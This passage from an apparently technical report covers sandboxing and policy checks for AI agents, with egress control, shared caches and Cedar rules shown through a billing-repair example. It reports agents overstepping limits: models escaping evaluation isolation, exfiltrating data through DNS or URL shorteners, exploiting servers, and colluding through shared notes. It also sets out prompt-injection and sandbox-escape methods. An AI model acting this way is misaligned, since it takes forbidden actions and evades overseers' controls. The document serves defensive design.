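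| gVisor, large cluster | 100,000 in 17.3 s | – | August 2026, Kim and Moritz |
| Firecracker, original design | Under 125 ms | Under 5 MB each | 2020, Agache and colleagues |
| Firecracker, current | Under 125 ms | Under 5 MiB each | 2026, Firecracker |
| Firecracker in Tracekit Box | Low hundreds of ms | – | October 2026, *Tracekit Box* |
| E2B microVM | 150 ms | – | Undated, Pillar Security |
| Confidential virtual machine | 18 s | – | 2025, Bodea and colleagues |

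Firecracker's advertised limits have not changed since Agache and colleagues published them in 2020, so they are a poor guide to what today's hardware can do. The memory figure covers only the monitor, and the guest's kernel, libraries and data need far more.

Kim and Moritz reached the gVisor total by spreading the sandboxes over thousands of machines, so each machine's share was modest. If there were 2,000 machines, each started 50 sandboxes, at about three per second.

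For the billing repair, a start time of 150 milliseconds is small enough to ignore, since even a new microVM for each of forty turns would add only six seconds in total. Loading the libraries and data that a script needs can take longer than starting the machine. *Readie* (2026) describes how to avoid this by starting sandboxes from saved copies of memory in which the libraries are already loaded. On 15,000 scripts, this shortened the start time and the total running time.

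### Comparing sandboxes for coding agents

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, November 2026), written for the security company Kudelski Security, compares four tools. nono and OpenShell restrict processes on the host's kernel, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox start virtual machines. Red Hat's test shows what a kernel flaw does to OpenShell in a standard container, and the same weakness should apply to nono.

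A sandbox's own rules often leave a way out, so most agents that misbehave will not need a kernel flaw. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, from September 2026, describes a test of Claude Code's built-in sandbox, two sandboxes that TNG developed, and nono. The testers built a fake application with API keys in a `.env` file, placed more secrets outside the working directory, and told the agent to escape. They switched off the agent's permission prompts so that only the sandbox could stop it. The agent tried six attacks, such as reading the keys, deleting files outside the directory and sending data out.

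None of the four sandboxes stopped all six attacks:

- **Claude Code's sandbox**, which used Seatbelt, blocked most harmful writes but allowed reads and network access. The agent sent the whole `.env` file to an outside server.
- **nono** could not protect `.env` on Linux without blocking the directory around it, and its network limits needed careful setup.
- **TNG's container** hid `.env` and restricted the network. The agent ran as the administrator inside and deleted the container's entire file system, but the host was unharmed.
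- **TNG's OMAC** restricts the harness itself and asks the user before granting access to a file, address or command. It protected `.env`, denied access outside the directory and sent network traffic through a proxy.

TNG names no specific failure for its own OMAC, although it says that no sandbox blocked everything. nono's problem comes from Landlock, whose rules grant access to a directory and everything beneath it. A later rule cannot revoke access to a single file inside that directory. The company in the billing repair should therefore leave secrets out of the copied code instead of relying on the sandbox to hide them.

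### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox is the new Kubernetes component for agents that each need their own persistent environment. It adds three main objects to the cluster. A `Sandbox` is one such environment. A `SandboxTemplate` holds settings for many sandboxes, including the container image and the type of isolation boundary. Engineers use a `SandboxClaim` to request a sandbox from a template without choosing its security settings.

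The objects manage a sandbox's lifecycle but do not isolate the code. In AWS Labs' version, the template selects either a standard container or gVisor. MicroVMs are only a future option because they would need nested virtualisation, which few of AWS's server types support. Clusters in AWS's Auto Mode, where AWS manages the machines, cannot run gVisor, so the guide's instructions for those clusters install only the standard container template. An agent in a `Sandbox` object may therefore be no more isolated than one in an ordinary container, and the company has to check which runtime its template selects.

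### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on November 9, 2026. They run a Pod or container task in its own Firecracker microVM with a separate kernel. An administrator turns this on with one setting in the Pod's description, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026). Cross (2026) adds in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* that customers pay only for the underlying servers. A confidential mode releases keys only after attestation.

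A sandbox can contain a script that attacks the kernel, but Red Hat's Kata test shows that a microVM alone will not stop an injected instruction from sending secrets out. Cross's claim that the sandbox contains prompt injection is therefore too broad.

AWS documents three limits. A server can run at most five sandboxes per vCPU, the unit of processing power that AWS rents out. The sandboxes cannot control a GPU directly (GPU passthrough). On processors with simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two threads, the sandboxes get half the compute. AWS normally counts each thread as a vCPU, but here it presumably leaves one thread per core idle so that sandboxes cannot spy on each other through a shared core.

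The number of sandboxes that fit on a server is roughly

$$N = \min\left(5V,\ \frac{M}{m},\ \frac{C}{c}\right),$$

where $V$ is the number of vCPUs, $M$ the server's memory, $m$ the memory per sandbox, $C$ the usable compute in vCPUs, and $c$ the average compute per sandbox. Take a server with 96 vCPUs and 384 GiB of memory. The ceiling is $5 \times 96 = 480$ sandboxes. $C$ is 96 without SMT and 48 with it.

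| Type of work | Memory each | Average vCPUs each | Sandboxes without SMT | Sandboxes with SMT | 
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing repair with a test suite | 4 GiB | 0.25 | 96 | 96 |
| Short scripts | 0.5 GiB | 0.25 | 384 | 192 |
| Agents mostly waiting for a model | 0.5 GiB | 0.05 | 480 | 480 |

SMT doesn't change how many billing repairs can run at once, because memory runs out first, but it halves the number of short scripts. Only the mostly idle agents reach the limit of five per vCPU. With SMT, that limit may be 240 agents in total if AWS counts only the usable half of the processor.

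The calculation leaves no memory for the host's own software. According to Unique AI's *Agent Sandboxes*, a sizing guide for another product, a machine with 8 vCPUs and 32 GiB of memory holds about six 4-GiB sandboxes. At that rate, the example server would hold 72 billing repairs instead of 96.

*TideSand* (2026) found that agents use the processor in short bursts, which averages also don't show, and keep their memory occupied between bursts. A server can therefore allocate more processor time than it has, as long as not too many test suites start together. It can do the same with memory only by compressing or moving out the memory of idle sandboxes, and restoring that memory causes a delay.

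### What AWS has proved about its hypervisor

Below all of these sandboxes, AWS's Nitro Hypervisor separates one customer's rented servers from another's. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to the memory, processor state and devices of virtual machines. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. AWS runs it on every server type based on its Graviton5 processor, and has proved four properties of its code:

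- No unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified hypercall (a request to the component) does exactly what its specification requires.
- The code never stops with a runtime error.
- The code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.

The proof covers every possible sequence of the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, whereas a test checks only particular cases. AWS has not yet extended the proof to the component's other calls. Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but AWS has verified only part of it.

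The proof assumes that the hardware is correct and that the Rust compiler translates the source code faithfully. A processor flaw that leaks data between virtual machines could therefore break the isolation without contradicting the proof. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

Saidi does not list Firecracker or the guests' kernels among the verified code. The proof is good evidence that another AWS customer cannot read the billing worker's memory. It does not show that a sandbox on the company's own server can contain `repair.py`, and it does not cover what the agent does to the database with valid credentials.

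### Sharing a GPU

A GPU is harder to share safely than a processor. Containers that use a GPU all send complicated requests to the same large driver in the host's kernel. Northflank's *GPU sandboxes* explains that a virtual machine can instead control the whole GPU through passthrough. This needs an IOMMU (hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach) and a virtual machine monitor that supports passthrough. Firecracker does not support it, so most sandbox services offer no GPUs. Northflank sells a sandbox service with GPUs, using Kata Containers.

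Passthrough gives one virtual machine the entire GPU, which is expensive if the agent needs it for only a few seconds at a time. Some NVIDIA GPUs can divide their memory and processing units among several tenants in hardware. Simple time-sharing lets tenants take turns but does not isolate their data in the GPU's memory. With any of these methods, the operator should clear that memory before the next tenant starts.

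The billing repair avoids the problem because its scripts do not need a GPU. The model runs on separate machines, and only the harness sends it requests. An agent that trains models or processes images in its sandbox would need GPU passthrough and could not use Nitro Sandboxes.

### Snapshots and leftover state

A snapshot saves a sandbox's disk and sometimes its memory, so work can pause and resume, or many sandboxes can start from one prepared state. AWS's Lambda MicroVMs, a managed service based on Firecracker, keep a suspended machine's memory and disk for up to eight hours without charging for compute, according to Firecracker. A billing migration that waits overnight for approval would exceed that limit, so the harness would have to save the work elsewhere.

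A memory snapshot contains everything the programs held at that moment, including any passwords and tokens. The company should therefore take reusable snapshots before the sandbox receives customers' data. Two sandboxes that start from the same snapshot also begin with the same random-number state and could generate identical encryption keys unless the system refreshes that state. *Readie* warns that letting different requests share live memory can weaken the isolation between them.

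Files left by one task can compromise the next. Suppose the billing agent follows the hostile log line and changes a script that the shell runs at startup. If the company reuses the sandbox for a payroll repair, the altered script runs with access to payroll data. This attack doesn't breach the sandbox boundary, because both tasks run inside it.

Using a new sandbox for every task prevents this, as long as the company checks what it carries over from one task to the next. A source-code change that an engineer can read is much safer to keep than a whole disk. Penligent, another security vendor, lists services that can delete idle sandboxes automatically and warns that a runtime that keeps everything becomes a lasting target.

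### Limits on processor time and spending

An agent can also slow every sandbox on a machine by running a script that loops endlessly or keeps starting copies of itself. Control groups can cap each sandbox's memory, processor time and number of processes. NVIDIA's *OpenSandbox Best Practices* distinguishes a Kubernetes request, which reserves part of the cluster, from a limit, which caps what the sandbox's commands may use. If requests are too low, Kubernetes packs too many sandboxes onto each machine, and they slow each other down when they are all busy.

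These caps limit the rate of use but not the total, so each task also needs a deadline. A sandbox limited to 2 vCPUs that gets stuck at 6 p.m. on Friday will have used 126 vCPU-hours by 9 a.m. on Monday. The cluster needs its own cap in case an agent starts many sandboxes. Porter's *Sandbox Capacity* describes a setting that caps the total processing power of all sandboxes.

Some services make the bill harder to predict. Lambda MicroVMs, for example, can expand to four times their normal size at busy moments, so a budget has to allow for that. None of these limits covers model fees, because the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox. The harness, or a gateway in front of the model, has to count those calls and stop the task when it reaches its budget.

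### Sandboxes that fail open

An AI agent can still run when its sandbox fails to start. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* documents this in a service that runs agents on a company's build machines. Before each run, the service looks for Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, a tool that restricts access to files and network addresses. If the tool is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, the agent runs without a sandbox and the service prints a warning in the job's log.

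The agent's work looks the same either way, and the log of a successful job might go unread. But the company's list of permitted addresses no longer applies, so the flow can contact any address the build machine can reach. This could happen to the billing repair after a routine change, such as a new container image without the tool. The same hostile log line that failed before the change could then leak the customer table.

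GitLab keeps the fallback so that flows still work on machines that cannot create a sandbox. An administrator can disable the fallback with a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". A job then fails if it cannot get a sandbox, and individual projects cannot override the setting in their configuration files.

The setting checks for a command named `srt` inside the job. A project that supplies its own image or setup script controls what that command does, so a program named `srt` that isolates nothing would pass. GitLab states that the requirement cannot guarantee isolation in such projects and recommends restricting network traffic with a firewall or cluster rule outside the job.

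The company can also test whether the sandbox blocks forbidden actions instead of looking for the tool. Before giving the agent work, the harness could run a harmless command that should fail, such as reading a decoy file outside the working directory or contacting a forbidden address, and stop if the command succeeds. AWS Labs' test script for Agent Sandbox tries two forbidden connections and passes only if the cluster blocks both. Such a test would catch a missing sandbox or a fake `srt`, but a sandbox that passes can still have a kernel flaw or a gap in a rule the test did not try.

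## Network access and services shared between sandboxes

A sandbox can work as designed and still leak data through a service the agent is allowed to contact. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a flaw in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work that runs its code in a virtual machine. The machine could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to function. Outside researchers reported that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The attack did not break out of the virtual machine, and the network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

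The billing repair has the same weakness, because a microVM does not limit where `repair.py` can send the log lines in its sandbox. Egress control limits this outgoing traffic.

### Controlling what leaves the sandbox

Egress control starts with default deny, which blocks every outbound connection that nobody has approved. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt included routine setup steps and an instruction to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences in the model are meant to catch instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network access and on which files Claude could read would have prevented the theft.

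People can approve exceptions to default deny. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends asking for approval each time, because an attacker could exploit a remembered approval.

The block may also be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, and the company later searched about 481 million. Testing the block by trying a forbidden connection before each run takes much less work than searching transcripts afterwards.

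Sandboxes also need limits on name resolution. Most connections begin with a lookup in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as `packages.example` into a numeric address. An agent can send data out in the requested name, which may reach a server that an attacker runs. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, notes that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. NVIDIA recommends restricting sandboxes to trusted resolvers, which are servers that answer lookups. A trusted resolver that forwards every lookup would still leak data, so it should refuse names that are not on the allowlist. The company could also give the sandbox no DNS access and let a proxy do the lookups.

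The sandbox can then reach the network only through a filtering proxy. The proxy checks each destination's domain name and IP address, because an approved name could point to an internal machine. Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard* describes a strict setup for agents that work on undisclosed software flaws. Each job gets its own microVM, which can reach only package registries, the public services that distribute software libraries. No policy can allow access to private networks or the cloud metadata service, where a rented server can often get its own credentials. The system destroys the microVM after a single violation.

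The proxy checks requests against an allowlist of destinations. After the Cowork flaw, Anthropic came to see each entry as a "capability grant" that lets the agent use every function the destination offers. If the company allows a code-hosting site so that the billing agent can read documentation, the agent may also be able to publish files there. Some services also forward requests elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

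To allow some functions of a site and refuse others, the proxy has to inspect the requests. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt it, which requires the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy can then permit downloads and refuse uploads. But a download request can also leak stolen data in its URL, so the proxy's rules should restrict the format of URLs too.

Inspection alone would not have prevented the Cowork leak, because the product has legitimate reasons to call the same interface. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy in the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying the machine's own session token, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses. Anthropic put it there because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that took full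 control of the machine could presumably tamper with the proxy.

Each destination also has to limit what a valid credential can do. In the billing repair, the sandbox's database login should work only on the test database.

### Counting the systems within reach

An allowlist shows where a sandbox may connect directly, but an attacker who takes over one of those services can use its connections too. A workload's reach is every destination it may contact plus everything that those services could contact if compromised. If $D(w)$ is the set of destinations that $w$ may contact directly, then

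$$R(w) = D(w) \cup \bigcup_{d \in D(w)} R(d).$$

Suppose the billing sandbox is allowed to contact a test database and a package proxy, which downloads software libraries from the internet and keeps copies. The package proxy stores its files on a separate server and verifies users through the company's login service, which looks them up in the staff directory. Below, an arrow from one system to another means that the first may open a connection to the second.

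```text
BEFORE: package proxy

sandbox --+--> test database
          |
          +--> package proxy --+--> file server
                               |
                               +--> login service --> staff directory
                               |
                               +--> any internet address

AFTER: offline mirror

sandbox --+--> test database
          |
          +--> offline mirror
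```

The allowlist has two entries both before and after the change. Before the change, the sandbox can reach five company systems (the test database, package proxy, file server, login service and staff directory) and the whole internet. Afterwards, it can reach only the test database and the mirror. If the company attaches the mirror as a read-only disk instead of running it as a server, the sandbox can reach only the test database.

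The mirror holds a fixed set of packages and cannot open connections. A separate import job downloads new packages, compares their hashes with approved values and copies them to the mirror. The agent's code never runs in that job. *Package Manager Sandboxing* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the package manager Homebrew is making a similar split. Its fetch phase has network access and can write to the caches, while its install phase runs offline and can only read them.

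A mirror can still deliver a malicious library if the import job approves it. The library will then run in the sandbox, though it will have few places to send data. The count also treats all systems alike, although a staff directory is worth more to an attacker than a test database of invented invoices. The count is most useful for finding connections that nobody intended to give the agent.

The company could instead keep the package proxy and put a second filter behind it that allows only the public registry. The proxy could then connect to one outside system instead of any internet address. That would still leave six systems within reach, so the mirror is the better choice when the company already knows which libraries a repair needs.

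### Changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got past their isolation through a package service they were allowed to use and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* reports that GitLab concluded an allowlist is not a trust boundary. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) adds that mirrors and build systems become part of the security boundary when they sit between an agent and the internet.

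According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company has since been building more isolated sandboxes for programs that run model-written code and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. It has also added network controls so that a single compromised workload or supporting service cannot provide a path to the internet or other internal networks. In the billing example, the second filter behind the package proxy would serve this purpose, because an attacker would have to defeat both the proxy and the filter. The filter would add less protection if it ran the same software as the proxy, since one flaw could defeat both.

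OpenAI is also automating tests in which its own models attack these boundaries. Its post gives no results for the new controls but acknowledges significant costs and delays to research. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports a two-week pause in one kind of training and a monitoring system that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

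On October 9, 2026, Anthropic went further in one respect, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures. Besides using URL shorteners, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

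A better allowlist might not have prevented the form submission, because allowing access to a website does not limit which buttons the agent can press there. Disconnecting the sandbox from the internet prevents such actions but also rules out evaluations that need the live web.

### Files that outside programs trust

An agent can affect systems outside its sandbox without a network connection through a trust handoff, in which a trusted program outside the sandbox acts on a file that the agent wrote inside it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports such flaws in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that an outside program would later run, load, scan or treat as safe.

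Suppose the billing agent follows the hostile log line and adds a command to a project settings file. The engineer opens the finished repair in an editor, which reads the file and runs the command with the engineer's permissions. Claude Code had a related weakness, in which settings in a downloaded project could run commands before the user agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed it by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading those settings.

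The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports the objection that such flaws are hard to exploit because a developer must first trust a poisoned project. Cohen and colleagues' company, Pillar Security, replies that developers take this risk every day. That is persuasive for the billing repair, because the engineer started the agent to use the files it produces.

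NVIDIA recommends several defences:

- The operating system should block the agent from writing outside its working directory.
- It should also block changes to the agent's own configuration files, even inside that directory. Only the user should edit them, by hand.
- Scripts that start automatically, such as those that launch a tool's server, should run inside the sandbox too.

The program that checks file paths must also follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, before it approves a path. Anthropic warns that a link in a permitted folder can otherwise lead outside that folder.

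For the billing repair, the harness could export a text patch instead of the whole directory and reject any patch that changes anything other than source code, tests and migrations. The build server should test the patch in a sandbox without deployment credentials, because the agent may have written the tests. These measures keep the agent's files from running unnoticed on the engineer's laptop. But the two edited source files will run in production with the billing service's permissions, so someone still has to review them.

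### Caches that connect separate agents

A shared cache can carry a file from one task to another with more authority. The article *your agent sandbox is a suggestion* describes a case on GitHub's automation service, where one workflow sorted incoming issues and another built the nightly release. Both used the same cache keys, the labels under which a workflow saves and finds files. Any GitHub user could trigger the first workflow, so an attacker could use it to contaminate the release. Each step was authorised, and no program escaped its sandbox.

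If one sandbox can write to a store and another can read from it, the first can influence the second, even when neither can contact the other. The diagram of the billing example would not show this influence, because it shows only the connections that a system can open. When $n$ sandboxes can all read and write one store, there are $n(n-1)$ such one-way links, or 2,450 for fifty sandboxes. If every sandbox can only read the store, there are none.

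In OpenAI's evaluations, agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for one another in the shared package service. They exchanged discoveries and sometimes adopted each other's goals. One agent paused over whether an action was authorised, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents read the messages and declined to take part.

Taking the service offline would not necessarily have stopped the notes. *deepy's shortform*, a forum post that recommends local copies of packages, warns that agents could still coordinate through a disconnected service if they can write to it. Each sandbox should therefore get a read-only copy of the packages and a private area for changes, which the company deletes after the task. Tasks with different levels of authority, such as sorting issues and building releases, should have separate caches.

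Ordinary workplace tools can link agents too. After the exercise with the malicious prompt, Anthropic's employees discussed it in Slack until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker string to the conversation to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. Willison (2026) quotes Green's warning that agents connected through email, Slack or shared documents provide "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and in this case one agent would pass a hostile instruction to the next.

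### Whether sandboxing is enough for capable agents

Security specialists disagree about whether a sandbox can contain an agent that is good at finding software flaws. Dinaburg (2026) concludes in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough, and reports that an OpenAI security model escaped an ordinary one three times when asked to. Schneier (2026) endorses that conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

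Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the July incident was a familiar design failure, because every agent could reach one shared component with network access. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, expect an attacker to break through eventually and add further defences to limit the damage. In the forum post, deepy similarly argues that a flaw in a proxy is much easier to find than a way through both gVisor and a hypervisor.

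Horatau's explanation fits the July incident, but it does not explain Dinaburg's result, which required no badly placed proxy. Dinaburg tested only one general-purpose virtual machine, and blames the result on the number of features open to attack, including the display. A microVM with five simulated devices has far fewer, but Dinaburg did not test one. Models have also become more capable since August, so a microVM that could have contained them then might no longer be able to.

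Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that monitors searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through the boundary of the company's own sandbox tools to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find misconfigurations that models had used. This supports fixing configurations first, but it is weak evidence that the tools would contain a model that tries hard to escape. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts before the tool call runs.

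Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mostly aims to assess other people's arguments. In Green's account, OpenAI's response made the July incident worse, because an internal team saw an agent posting messages in May and did nothing. The company later rebuilt the package service without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. This part of Green's assessment supports Horatau's view that better security practice would have helped. The warning about worms is harder to address with better sandboxes, because each agent could stay inside a sound boundary and still receive a hostile instruction through a channel its owner wants it to use.

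The agent's behaviour also affects how much the sandbox has to withstand. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same evaluation, and found that running it with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. An attacker who controls the prompt could remove that benefit, so the network controls are still needed.

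Full disconnection would close the network routes, but it would also prevent much of the work people want from agents. Dinaburg lists downloading and building software, doing research and running services among the reasons people use a virtual machine. Anthropic runs code from its chat service in temporary gVisor containers without access to the user's files, which it notes limits both the possible damage and what Claude can do. Strong isolation can also hide the agent from defenders. Companies found that their security software could not inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine.

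The delay from blocking network access depends on how often a task needs a package that the mirror lacks. Suppose that importing one takes two hours, including a security review. If one billing repair in twenty needs a missing package, the average delay is $0.05 \times 120 = 6$ minutes per repair. For an agent that tries out unfamiliar libraries and needs a missing package in half of its tasks, the average is an hour per task. Blocking the network can also save time. Anthropic's users saw 84% fewer permission prompts after Claude Code gained a sandbox that denies network access by default and lets the agent work freely inside it.

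In the billing repair, the company can disconnect the sandbox that runs the agent's code from everything except the test database. The harness still needs to reach the model, the logs and the migration service. If the agent has to search the web for an error message, it can do so from a second sandbox that holds no customer data. The query could still contain a customer's name, so the harness has to check it before sending it.

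## Deciding whether to allow a single tool call

In the billing repair, the harness can still call the migration service, and network rules can't distinguish a migration that adds a column from one that deletes the invoices table. Distinguishing them requires a check that reads each request before it takes effect. The policy decision point evaluates the request against rules and returns permit or deny. The policy enforcement point, which every request must pass through, enforces that decision. The two components can run in one program or on separate machines.

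### The reference monitor and three places to put it

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access a program attempts. Anderson required that the system always invoke the monitor, that the programs it checks be unable to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. Agents' owners can put such a check in the harness, at a tool gateway or in the operating system, and each location makes a different requirement hard to meet.

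A harness can check each tool call with a hook, a function that runs before the call. Claude Code, Cursor and LangChain all offer hooks. A hook can be very small, and it receives the tool's name and full arguments, but it can't monitor what a script such as `repair.py` does once it starts. Code that can write to the harness's files may also be able to remove the hook.

A tool gateway is a separate service between the harness and the tools. The agent's code can't edit it, and a security team can review it without reading the harness. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for placing the check there because a model cannot be responsible for enforcing limits on itself. However, a gateway checks only the traffic that goes through it, so if the migration service also accepts direct connections, a script can skip the check.

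The operating system comes closest to checking everything, because scripts need the kernel to open files and connections. But the kernel handles a database migration as bytes on an encrypted connection, so it can't distinguish an added column from a deleted table. Linux also has tens of millions of lines of code, far too many to verify in full.

For the billing repair, the gateway is the best place to enforce the rule about migrations, if the migration service refuses all other callers. The operating system and network rules then block attempts to bypass the gateway.

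### From a tool call to an answer

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS developed and has since moved to CNCF. A Cedar request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context that holds any other facts. When the billing agent asks to apply its migration, the gateway could handle the call like this:

1. The gateway parses the tool call and rejects it if the arguments have the wrong form.
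2. It takes the principal from the agent's signed token, and the action and resource from the tool's name and configuration.
3. A parser reads the migration and lists the tables and operations in the context.
4. The decision point evaluates the rules.
5. The gateway forwards the call or returns a refusal, and records the decision.

Two rules are enough to show the evaluation:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"billing-repair",
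  action == Action::"apply_migration",
  resource == Database::"production-billing"
)
when { context.tables == ["invoices"] };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"apply_migration",
  resource
)
when {
  context.operations.containsAny(["drop_column", "drop_table"])
};
```

Suppose the agent first submits a migration that adds the missing column, and later one that also drops a column it considers unused.

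| Part of the request | Where it comes from | Adds a column | Adds one and drops another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Signed token | `billing-repair` | `billing-repair` |
| Tables | Migration parser | `invoices` | `invoices` |
| Operations | Migration parser | `add_column` | `add_column`, `drop_column` |
| `permit` rule | – | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| `forbid` rule | – | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
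| **Decision** | – | **Allow** | **Deny** |

A migration on the customer table would satisfy neither rule, and Cedar would deny it because nothing permits it. This behavior, called default deny, suits agents because whoever writes the policy has to foresee only the calls that the repair needs, not every harmful call.

Default deny seems to make `forbid` rules pointless. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains that they protect against later mistakes. If a colleague adds a rule next month that permits every migration by every agent, the `forbid` rule will still stop dropped columns. For a request $q$, a set of permit rules $P$ and a set of forbid rules $F$, the decision is

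$$\text{allow}(q) = \Big(\bigvee_{p \in P} p(q)\Big) \wedge \neg \Big(\bigvee_{f \in F} f(q)\Big).$$

Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule matches. The order of the rules has no effect, and adding a working `forbid` rule can never allow a request that Cedar already denied. AWS has proved that Cedar's evaluator denies requests by default, gives `forbid` rules priority over `permit` rules, and reaches the same decision whatever the order of the rules.

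Open Policy Agent, the engine that Omega uses, is more general than Cedar. Its language, Rego, evaluates structured data of any shape and can return any result, so a company can use it for cluster settings and web requests as well as tool calls. Anyone writing a Rego policy has to set the default answer and decide how conflicting rules combine, while Cedar fixes both. Cedar also leaves out loops, which makes its rules easier to analyse mathematically.

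### Fixed rules and models that judge

A company can also ask a second model whether a call is acceptable, which can cover cases that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, a migration that sets the tax on every invoice to zero touches only `invoices` and drops nothing, so the two Cedar rules allow it. A model that reads the migration alongside the engineer's request might notice that the change is unrelated to a missing column.

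Cedar applies fixed rules, so it gives identical requests the same answer, and repeating a refused request doesn't help an attacker. A model used as a judge may give different answers to the same request. Removing the randomness from its output helps only when the text is identical, and an attacker can reword the request. If the judge catches 95% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker with twenty tries succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$.

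An attacker may also be able to mislead a judge by influencing the text it reads. The hostile log line could include a claim that the finance team has approved the transfer of the customer table. Hiding the logs from the judge reduces this risk, but the agent might copy the same claim into a comment in the migration.

Measured error rates for the two approaches are hard to compare. Llama Guard's 54% detection rate is for classifying content, not for deciding whether a particular agent may make a particular call, and Omega's perfect score came from testing rules on the attacks they were written to stop. Barring bugs, a rule engine applies its rules correctly, so its failures come from missing rules, wrong rules and false input.

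A judge is safest as an additional `forbid`, because an attacker who persuades it then gains only what the fixed rules already permit. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that can consult a model-based score, for example to refuse a call when a prompt-attack detector gives a high confidence score. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a low one will block legitimate work.

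### The Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke published the Open Agent Passport (OAP), a specification for fixed checks inside the harness, in March 2026. A passport is a signed credential that lists an agent's capabilities and limits, such as the largest payment it may make. A policy pack holds the rules for one kind of action. Before each tool call, a hook runs these checks:

1. It denies the call if the passport is inactive or does not list the capability.
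2. It finds the policy pack for that capability, and denies the call if there is none.
3. It denies the call if the passport's owner has not passed the level of identity check that the pack requires.
4. It denies the call if any rule in the pack finds a violation, such as a payment over the limit.
5. Otherwise it allows the call.

The hook signs a record of every decision. The rules contain only comparisons and membership tests, so each evaluation always finishes. The specification provides for human approval, but the reference software did not yet implement it.

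Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. It produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 policy decisions. In the easiest of five tiers, the policy allowed large transfers to almost any recipient, and players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). The model requested no transfer in 202 of the 788 attempts, and the policy check denied only 5 of the 586 requests that reached it. In the hardest tier, all 879 attempts failed, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

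The 0% rate follows almost automatically from the policy. The hardest tier's passport listed no capabilities and had a $0 limit, so the hook would have refused a genuine customer's transfer too. The contest gives some evidence that players could not talk their way past the hook, even when they had convinced the model. It does not show how well OAP separates good transfers from bad ones, which would require a policy that permits some transfers and a count of those wrongly allowed and wrongly refused. The evidence is also limited because players chose their own tiers and mostly relied on persuasion rather than technical attacks.

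The easiest tier is more informative about models because it tested the acting model with almost no policy to back it up. Three in four attacks succeeded. A separate judge that never talks to the attacker might do better.

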